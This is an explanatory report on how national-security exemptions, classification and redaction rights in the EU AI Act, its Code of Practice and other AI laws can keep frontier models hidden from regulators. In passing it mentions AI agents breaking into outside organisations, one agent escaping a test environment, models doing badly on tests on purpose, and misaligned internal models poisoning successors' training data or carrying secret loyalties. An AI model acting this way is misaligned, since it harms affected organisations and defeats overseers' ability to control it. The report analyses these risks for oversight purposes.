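# National-security exemptions and classified work in the oversight of AI developers

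## How AI developers are overseen and where official secrecy enters

Laws on artificial intelligence usually contain a national-security exemption, which releases military, intelligence and defence activities from some or all of the law's rules. These exemptions matter more than they did a few years ago because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do classified work for governments. A developer may answer to a regulator for one part of its business and to a defence ministry or an intelligence service for another, even when both parts use the same model.

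An AI developer's civilian overseers are regulators, government safety institutes, courts, legislatures, and outside evaluators appointed by law or by the developer itself. They work outside the military and intelligence services, though the separation is not always clear. The main US testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

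### What an overseer tries to learn

An overseer wants to know which models a company has, what they can do, who uses them, and under what safeguards. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) turned these questions into a list that a developer could answer about the models it runs internally. The developer would explain how each internal model relates to the public ones, how long the model works without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access.

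Regulators can learn much of what they need to know about a publicly sold model without asking, because customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model that only employees use produces no such signals, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out that it exists (Kwon and Casper, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal bill, and finds a circular problem in which overseers need information to know where to look but can get it only by looking. The federal bill would let officials demand a company's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying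 test data, and no independent party verifies them.

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model only when the company announced it or chose to notify them. He sorted the duties then emerging into four groups: to notify the government before a large training run, to describe the security around it, to report big data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. He also doubted that anyone could hide a frontier model for long, because training one takes vast, visible infrastructure that only a handful of companies can afford.

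That point is fair for buildings but weaker for models, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. Belfield allowed for this by suggesting regular usage reports, and random electronic challenges to individual chips that would show whether a chip was busy with an unreported job. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, relied more on people. They wanted officials to interview developers' employees regularly and to place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. There is some evidence that inside access helps outsiders find problems. Charnock and colleagues report that a member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and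 discovered several new vulnerabilities.

### Why an undisclosed model matters

An undisclosed model is a model, or a materially different version of one, that nobody has told the overseer about. Such models matter partly because companies often run internal models with fewer restraints. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can write code and launch training runs. The work these systems do shapes later products. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a system could distort safety research or poison its successors' training data if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, or if an intruder had tampered with it. An overseer who tested only the finished product would not know what had caused its problems.

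*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power over a state. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do their work would remove that check. The paper describes several routes. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Insiders could build in a secret loyalty that survives when an army or a ministry adopts the system. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities, such as strategic planning, weapons design or hacking, that far exceed those of anyone who might resist them.

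Concealing a model most directly worsens the risks of secret loyalties and exclusive access. People who do not know a model exists cannot examine it for a hidden loyalty. A small group can also keep exclusive access more easily when legislators, rivals and most of its own colleagues do not know to ask for it.

One objection to this argument is that it concerns systems more capable and more deeply embedded in armed forces than any yet used for such a purpose. Another is that disclosure would not stop a leader who already controls the government and openly uses a well-known model. Spreading dangerous capabilities more widely, so that no one holds them alone, also has risks. Still, some checking is justified even if misuse is unlikely, because the people best placed to misuse a hidden model are largely the people who would decide whether to hide it.

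### The case for secrecy

The basic argument for secrecy, which most people accept in some form, is that an adversary who knows a plan can defeat it. A detailed account of how an AI developer monitors its internal models shows an attacker what to evade, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could exploit the same account. Figures on computing power reveal a company's strategy and may push its competitors to speed up. Model weights are worth stealing because whoever copies them has the model, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond in an emergency. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The risk of theft also grows with each additional office that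 holds the details.

There are also arguments for keeping tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring unwelcome attention. Publishing a list of hacking tasks would show foreign intelligence services which attacks a government considers feasible.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk by publishing summaries and giving regulators a fuller report through secure channels, sometimes delaying any publication. This seems right for trade secrets, because a company may show its own material to anyone it trusts, but it cannot decide for itself who sees classified information.

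### Classification, clearances and need-to-know

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret and that only authorised people may see. The basic US rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, publishes. An official may classify something only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, which the president, the vice president and designated agency heads hold and can delegate in writing.
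- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons, intelligence methods, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official expects its release to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure. Plain "damage" makes the information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. If the official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the classification normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material.

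Whether AI work can be classified depends in large part on the condition about government ownership or control. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers does not ordinarily meet that condition, but one it builds for an agency may. A company cannot classify anything by itself. If a contractor believes it has produced something that needs classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

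To see classified information, a person must be officially found eligible (usually called having a clearance), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know". The last requirement means that someone in the executive branch must determine that the person requires that particular information for a lawful government task, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. According to a government briefing booklet reposted by The Black Vault, whoever holds the material is responsible for checking. An inspector from a civilian regulator could therefore hold the right clearance and still depend on the consent of the agency whose project is in question.

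An agency can limit knowledge of a project to a small group by placing it in a special access program when it judges the ordinary classification rules too weak for an exceptional threat. Even the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, may have access to the most sensitive of these programs only through its director. If the existence of a record is itself secret, an agency may respond to a request for it by refusing to confirm or deny that it exists.

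A cleared overseer, one whose staff hold clearances and may see classified material they need for their work, is in a better position but can still be denied information. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that in several countries, the statutes that let parliamentary bodies see secrets also keep particular operations from them. Canada's committee of parliamentarians can review any national-security activity unless it is still under way and a minister finds that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. Germany's parliamentary panel oversees three intelligence services but not the German army's cyber forces.

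### Four ways secrecy stops an overseer

A scope exclusion puts an activity outside a law. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes systems with exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. When an exclusion applies, the developer does not have to file anything about the activity with the overseer or explain why it has not filed, and the overseer may never learn that the exclusion applies.

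A redaction right is milder because the developer must still disclose the document, though it may withhold parts of it. SB 53 permits redactions on several grounds, including national security. Readers of a redacted document can see that something was withheld and can press for it.

Oversight is harder when the duty to answer applies in full but the person who could answer would commit a crime by doing so. An engineer who describes a classified project to a regulator who lacks clearance makes an unauthorised disclosure, however good the regulator's reasons for asking. The sanctions range from a reprimand or loss of clearance to criminal prosecution, so few employees would take the risk.

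Finally, the overseer's own tests and rules may be secret. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, sets up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order also provides for a voluntary framework for developers. In August 2026 the White House conceded that this framework was unclassified but still declined to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Without such information, outsiders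 cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

A project may be both excluded from a law's scope and classified. If a legislature repealed the exclusion, the classification would still be a barrier to oversight.

### What secrecy can hide

Four different things may be out of an overseer's sight. The illustrations below are hypothetical.

| Hidden item | Illustration | What the overseer can still do |
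|---|---|---|
| A use | An intelligence service runs a well-known model on intercepted messages | Test the model, without knowing the setting |
| A test result | A classified score shows that a known model can break into well-defended networks | Run its own tests, if it has the expertise |
| A version of a known model | An agency receives a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests | Test the known version, though the results may not carry over |
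| A whole model | A company trains a model that only one agency or a few insiders may use | Very little, unless someone talks or the computing gives it away |

The rows run roughly from least to most serious for the oversight of a developer, based on how much secrecy limits the overseer's ability to ask questions. Harm to the public may not follow that order, since a hidden use of a familiar model could hurt more people than a secret model that nobody uses. Test results are the hardest to place. An intelligence agency may be the only body able to run a good test for hacking or weapons, and the score it keeps secret could be the one fact that would have changed a regulator's mind.

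AI developers commonly make different versions of a model. In June 2026 the Brennan Center (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of another model, Claude Mythos 5. Both of those names were public, but a further version without a public name would count as an undisclosed model if it differed materially. The term "materially" is imprecise. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's code of practice leaves providers to determine which changes are material, and that companies may adjust internal systems continuously, without a release date that would naturally prompt a review.

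### Who shelters whom

One way secrecy rules could hide a model is through a developer's work for a government agency. A company that does not want to discuss a model could take on defence work, move the model or part of the project onto a classified network (a government computer network, separate from the public internet, that is approved for classified information), and tell its regulators that it is not free to speak. But the company cannot classify anything without a willing official, and a regulator can at least ask the agency whether the claim of secrecy is genuine.

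In the other form, an agency runs a secret project inside a developer. Officials ask the company to train or adapt a model, and they classify the work. They rely on the company's data centres and on a few cleared employees, who may not tell their colleagues what they are doing. The officials who have a motive to hide the model can therefore also classify it, and the company may be reluctant or only partly informed. If a regulator asks about the project, the agency might not confirm that it exists. The two forms can merge when a company's leaders and an agency's officials both want to keep the same model secret and neither has a reason to expose the other.

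## The military and national-security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product that companies supply or put to use. It treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots, while an AI system is a finished tool built around a model. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops and supplies a model or system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system. The distinction between models and systems matters for classified work because the main military exclusion mentions only systems, while the duties that most affect frontier developers concern models.

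### What Article 2(3) leaves out

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Under this paragraph, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences concerning national security, whomever they entrust with the work. The paragraph then excludes AI systems, but only "where and in so far" as companies or public bodies supply or use them "exclusively" for the military, for defence or for national security. Its last sentence deals with systems that are not supplied in the Union but whose output is used there.

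The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. It applies separately to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) defines these terms. Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the Union in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Putting into service means supplying it to its first user, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. Use covers anything a deployer does with it afterwards. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers remote face recognition for both law enforcement and national security. The company must comply with the Act because some of its customers are police forces. An intelligence service that uses the same product to gather intelligence does not have to comply, because its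 own use is exclusively for national security.

The phrase "where and in so far" allows a product to be split in this way. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, is less clear. Its opening sentence omits "exclusively", and its closing sentence puts a civilian system that someone uses for defence outside the Act's scope. Read alone, these sentences could mean that one military customer exempts the whole product. But the recital also places mixed-purpose systems within the Act and requires their providers to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Its sentences are consistent only if the military use is outside the Act and the civilian supply stays inside it, which is how the European Commission reads them in its non-binding guidelines. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

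The exclusion also depends on the purpose of the system and applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private company that runs surveillance for an intelligence agency therefore benefits from it as much as the agency does. For the same reason, a defence ministry gets no exemption merely for being a defence ministry.

The Act normally covers foreign companies if people in the Union use what their systems produce, so that nobody can avoid it by moving servers abroad. Without the sentence about output in Article 2(3), this rule would also affect allied armies. That sentence lifts the rule for defence. If an American company runs a system in Virginia and sends its analysis to a military headquarters in Belgium, the Act does not apply, provided that the headquarters uses the analysis only for defence.

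### Civilian use, and who decides

Under recital 24, an excluded military system falls under the Act when somebody uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. The organisation that puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies, and the European Commission adds that the organisation must check this before the new use begins. If an army lends an image-analysis system to a rescue agency after a flood, for example, the agency takes on whatever duties the Act attaches to such a system. The company that built the system may hold technical records the agency needs, and some of those records may be classified.

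Nobody has to approve a claim of exclusion in advance. Article 2(3) does not provide for an application, a certificate or a notice to a regulator, so the provider or the ministry initially decides alone whether the exclusion applies. The Commission and national authorities can challenge that decision later, if they hear about it. National supervision has been slow to start. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

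The hardest judgement is often whether a purpose counts as national security. The Court of Justice has defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify. The Act covers police work, even when it concerns threats to the public, and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

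However, terrorism can be a matter for the police as well as intelligence services. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), points out that the Court separates national from public security largely by how serious and immediate a threat is. A company has to classify its system when first selling it, before anyone knows which threats a customer will use the system against. Vogiatzoglou also fears that some governments will stretch "national security" to cover border management.

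### The official reasons and the negotiations

Recital 24 justifies the military and national-security parts of the exclusion separately. For defence, it cites the particular character of national and common EU defence policy, and public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. For national security, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the responsibility of each member state alone, and the operational needs of the security services and the national rules that already govern them.

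These are serious reasons. A regulator in Brussels that could demand details of member states' targeting or interception tools would hold secrets from 27 governments, some of which do not share such secrets with each other. An operation might also fail if it had to wait for a conformity assessment. The appeal to international law is less convincing for AI models. States that have accepted the main 1977 protocol on the law of armed conflict must review whether new weapons are lawful, but each state conducts its own review. These reviews do not require a developer to test whether a general-purpose model could escape control, or to tell an outside body that the model exists.

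The exclusion became broader during the negotiations. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, left out only systems with exclusively military purposes. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (where national governments negotiate EU laws), proposed a compromise text. It described international law as the better framework for military AI, in a passage quoted by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022), and recital 24 uses almost the same wording. The Council's text later extended the exclusion to defence and national security, while the European Parliament's position of June 2023 limited it to military purposes. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists that obtained records of the governments' talks, reported in January 2025 that France had led the push for the broad exclusion.

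According to Vogiatzoglou, the governments first sought a national-security exception covering both public and private bodies in 2021, in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy that never became law. They were responding to a 2020 Court of Justice ruling. The AI Act contains an almost identical clause, so the words "regardless of the type of entity" were deliberate.

### Two rulings on private companies

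The Court of Justice decided *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* on the same day in October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that required telecommunications companies to give intelligence agencies bulk records of calls and messages. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to keep such records. Governments argued that EU law did not apply because national security was their responsibility alone.

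The Court disagreed. In *Privacy International*, it held that a national measure taken to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", a passage the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it limited the exception to what a state does by itself. Once a government places duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law governs what those companies do.

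The Court still allowed some of the surveillance. A government facing a serious threat that was real and either present or foreseeable could order general retention of records for a limited time, subject to independent review. Security concerns therefore gave governments more freedom under EU law but did not exempt them from it.

Vogiatzoglou says the AI Act arguably departs from these rulings because it excludes private companies' work for security services as well as the services' own work. In her view, the case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion. She adds that the Court has long read security exceptions strictly.

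The AI Act differs from the privacy legislation the Court was interpreting in 2020. That legislation already covered telecommunications companies, and governments were trying to remove some of those companies' activities from it. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators chose not to regulate certain systems in the first place. The companies in the older cases were also acting under compulsion, whereas an AI developer usually sells to a ministry by choice. The Court therefore seems more likely to read "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly than to strike out the exclusion. Even a narrow reading would help an overseer, because it would be difficult for a company to avoid the Act by labelling a product military while selling much the same thing to civilians.

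Other EU laws continue to apply where the AI Act does not. Vogiatzoglou argues that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still cover a security service's system if it uses personal data that a private company first collected. These laws protect the people whose data is used, but they do little to help find an undisclosed model, because a data-protection authority has no particular reason to ask what a model can do or whether it has a more capable successor.

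### Whether the exclusion reaches general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the Act has placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53 they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation. Article 2(3) does not expressly lift any of these duties.

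The wording of Article 2 gives the strongest reason to think that the Act's obligations for AI models survive the military exclusion. Paragraph 3 excludes "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in paragraphs 6 and 8 cover "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers, also names models separately, as it still does in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators could have mentioned models in paragraph 3 too. The Court's habit of reading security exceptions strictly also supports this interpretation, as does the nature of the technology. The phrase "exclusively for military purposes" fits a finished tool better than a model that can write poems and find software flaws.

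On the other side, the opening reservation in Article 2(3) covers the entire Act. If a report to Brussels would reveal what a member state's intelligence service can do, that state could argue that the duty to report affects its competence over national security, whether the report concerns a system or a model. The reasons in recital 24 also apply to both. It would be odd for the Act to exempt an army's tool but require the supplier to report on the model inside it, including test results that might be the most sensitive part. The negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models late, so they may have forgotten to update the older exclusion, though that is harder to believe because they mentioned models a few lines further down.

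The Court of Justice has not ruled on this question. For a model that is also on sale to the public, the first reading is clearly better, because the duties arise from the public sale and having a military customer as well does not change that. For a model that a developer makes only for a state, the argument from the opening reservation is much stronger, and a cautious lawyer could advise either way.

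### Research and the 2026 amendments

A developer may not need the military exclusion while a model is still in development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, even once they are in use. The official aim, in recital 25, is to protect scientific freedom and innovation. Either paragraph could cover a classified project in its early stages, although neither concerns secrecy. The developer would not have to say who it was working for.

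It is not entirely clear how far Article 2(8) shields an advanced model. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. A developer could answer that it is not yet a provider and that its work is still research. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a reluctant developer could also cite Article 2(8) to resist such an evaluation.

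The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed Article 2 in several places but left the military and research exclusions as they were. It also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, a system that returns from military to civilian use will be subject to fewer duties than the Act's full text suggests.

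### What the Code of Practice lets companies withhold

Most frontier developers plan to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models by following a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

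That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires several documents, and its secrecy terms vary by document.

| Document | What the signatory may withhold from the regulator |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, describing how the company manages risk in general | Nothing |
| Model report, describing one model's risks and safeguards | Whatever national security laws that bind the company require it to withhold |
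| Serious-incident report | Whatever other EU law requires it to withhold |

The clause on model reports allows a company to redact text only when a law requires it, not merely because a ministry would prefer it. The clause is not limited to the laws of EU countries, so an American developer could rely on American classification rules. The clause itself also does not require the company to name the law or describe what it has removed.

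For incident reports, however, the Code allows redactions only to comply with other EU law, which on its face excludes redactions required by American secrecy rules. If a model caused a serious cybersecurity breach during classified work in the United States, a signatory would be committed to reporting it to the EU within five days, but American law might make the report a crime, and the Code has no provision for resolving that conflict.

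Signatories must give the regulator their safety framework unredacted, and it must describe whether and by what process governments influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. The regulator would learn from a truthful answer that an agency has a say, though the answer need not reveal any project. The Code also defines "model" broadly. A company assessing a model's risks must normally consider all the versions that together create them, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards. A version supplied to an agency without the usual refusals could therefore belong in the report on the public model.

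The Code cannot override the Act. Signing the Code does not limit the Commission's legal powers to ask for more, and a company that follows it may still be in breach of the Act.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to 高, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before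 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Office has begun to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. At least one of the agents had escaped from a test environment, so Article 2(8) might be an obstacle even in a case with no military secrets.

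Those incidents were already public. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The Office has little capacity to discover such incidents itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at about the same time. This channel may matter more for finding undisclosed models, although it does not release anyone from a duty to protect classified information.

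The July 2026 amendments gave the Office further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Its officials may enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but most frontier developers' main laboratories are outside the Union. These powers serve to enforce the Act's duties, which do not apply to a system that Article 2(3) excludes, though the Office may still have grounds to ask whether a claim of exclusion is correct. When an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or system, the Office must work with the national market surveillance authority, so a defence ministry would deal partly with officials of its own state.

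### One model and a defence ministry

Suppose a frontier developer sells its newest general-purpose model throughout the EU, and the defence ministry of a member state wants to use it. Which duties under the Act still apply depends on what the ministry receives. The table assumes the ministry uses the model only for defence.

| What the ministry receives | Duties on the AI system | Duties on the model |
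|---|---|---|
| The public model | None for the ministry's use; the developer's civilian products stay covered | All remain |
| A version tuned for the ministry | None | All remain for the public model; the tuned version probably belongs in its risk assessment |
| A model trained only for the ministry | None | Disputed: all remain or none do |

If the ministry buys the public model, the AI Office loses little oversight of the model itself, though it may not learn how the ministry uses it. The developer must still document the model, test it and report serious incidents, and the Office can demand access to the same model that the ministry uses. Under the Code, the developer should update its model report when the model's use changes materially, but secrecy laws may require it to delete a passage about military use.

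The Act is harder to apply to a version tuned for military use. The developer might train the model further on military documents and remove its refusals to help with hacking. The system that the ministry runs would be outside the Act, but the developer would keep all its duties for the public model. The Code's definition of a model suggests that the developer should consider the tuned version when it assesses the public model's risks, because that version combines the most advanced capabilities with fewer safeguards and might be the most dangerous one in existence. But secrecy laws could force the developer to redact everything about it, and a lawyer who thinks that Article 2(3) covers models would leave it out from the start. The Office could then test the public version thoroughly and still misjudge what the tuned one can do. If the ministry did the tuning itself, the developer might not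 know enough to report anything.

When the developer trains a separate model for the ministry, it owes the Office the same documents as for any other advanced model, with redactions where secrecy laws require them. This applies only if the developer has placed the model on the market and the exclusion does not extend to models. A paid supply to a ministry probably counts as placing the model on the market, since it is a supply in the course of business. That would be easier to dispute if the ministry commissioned the model and put it into service under its own name, because the ministry might then be the provider. If either condition is not met, the developer owes the Office nothing, and the Office could learn of the model only through a leak, a whistleblower or a later civilian release.

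Vogiatzoglou doubted in 2024 that many companies would make a product only for security services, because it might not be worth the cost. This argument is more persuasive for a small supplier of border cameras than for a frontier developer, which can adapt a model it already has for a fraction of the cost of building a new one. An advanced capability is therefore more likely to go unnoticed by the AI Office in an adapted model than in a new one. The Act's broad concept of a model could also help most with adapted versions, if the Office asks every provider which versions exist and who has them.

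## Exclusions and redaction rights in other AI laws

A company that relies on the EU AI Act's military exclusion does not have to tell the regulator. Other AI laws handle national security in different ways. A Council of Europe treaty lets each state decide whether its security services must follow the treaty's rules. South Korea, like the EU, excludes defence and security systems from its law. California keeps most duties in force and lets developers redact what they publish, though its law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. How likely an overseer is to learn about a model depends heavily on which method legislators chose.

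### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds governments but does not bind companies directly. A state that joins must ensure that its public authorities, and private firms acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they build or use AI. The state may choose its own measures for other private firms but must declare what they are.

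Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) treats national security and national defence separately. Under paragraph 2, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. A government that joins can therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services, and Article 3 does not require it to announce its choice.

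Security activities covered by the exemption must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), any interference with human rights must have a basis in law, preserve the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. States that have joined the main human-rights treaties already have to meet these standards, so the requirement adds little. A state may use the exemption "with the understanding that" it complies, and this wording leaves unclear whether a breach would make the convention's other duties apply.

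Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised paragraph 2 as a "blanket exemption". The exemption is broad, covering private contractors as well as agencies, but it applies only so far as the work relates to national security. The convention still covers a system's civilian uses and ordinary police work. The condition could help someone whom an intelligence service had wrongly tracked with face recognition. It would be much less help to a regulator trying to find out whether a developer had built a new model for that service, because the model's existence alone might not interfere with anyone's rights.

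Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the convention without giving states a choice or attaching a condition. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence matters, and noted that other international law still applies to military AI. The boundary between defence and national security could matter because some countries run their signals-intelligence services from the defence ministry. A government that described such a service's work as defence would avoid even the condition in paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

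The EU seems unlikely to use the option to apply the convention to security services. In a proposal for a Council decision, the European Commission (2025) described national-security activities as excluded, as though states had no choice.

These exemptions do little to weaken oversight of frontier developers, because the convention provides little of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the convention's risk rules address AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. States that signed it took on no duty aimed at those models.

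### South Korea's exclusion

South Korea's main AI law, known as the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The research centre CSET translates its full title as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Unlike the convention, the act places duties directly on companies. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) summarise these duties in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*. A company whose system exceeds a set amount of training computation must identify, assess and reduce the risks. If the science ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate, and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing.

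The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence and security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The word "solely" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU Act. A general-purpose model sold to Korean businesses would presumably stay under the Act even if the army also used it, while a model that only the army used would not. The ministry would also lose its power to investigate the army's model, since that power depends on a suspected violation of the Act. It might still examine whether the model was really used only for defence or security, but it would need some reason for suspicion.

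Chang and colleagues, who work for Korean digital-rights and civil-society groups, report that legislators added the exclusion at the request of the National Intelligence Service. The government and the National Assembly argued that separate legislation should govern defence and security systems. This argument is reasonable, since officials who supervise commercial AI may be poor judges of a military system, and South Korea has a hostile neighbour that would value the details. Chang and colleagues mainly object that the Assembly could have covered these systems from the start and let later, specialised laws replace the general rules. Because the Assembly excluded them instead, no AI-specific statute covers them until legislators write one.

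The critics also had reason to distrust the military and the intelligence service. President Yoon Suk-yeol had declared martial law with the military's involvement a few weeks before the Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the intelligence service has a long record of political interference.

On 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a separate bill to set up a national strategy and legal framework for AI in the defence sector, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). A law about the armed forces would not necessarily cover the intelligence service, which had asked for the exclusion.

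### Unpublished rules in twenty jurisdictions

Outsiders may be unable to check a government's claim that separate rules govern military AI. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and South Korea. They collected 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals, but chose to leave out everything on defence and national security. They explain that exclusions similar to the EU's recur across the sample, and that governments often regulate AI in these fields through unpublished documents. They did not count the exclusions, so the first point is an observation from reading the laws rather than a measured result.

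The researchers searched for civilian rules in official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using the same search terms everywhere, and asked an outside expert to verify each jurisdiction's results. When they found nothing in South Africa, they recorded a confirmed absence. This method works for civilian rules because governments normally publish the ones they expect people to follow. A secret defence rule would not turn up in such a search, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no such rule exists.

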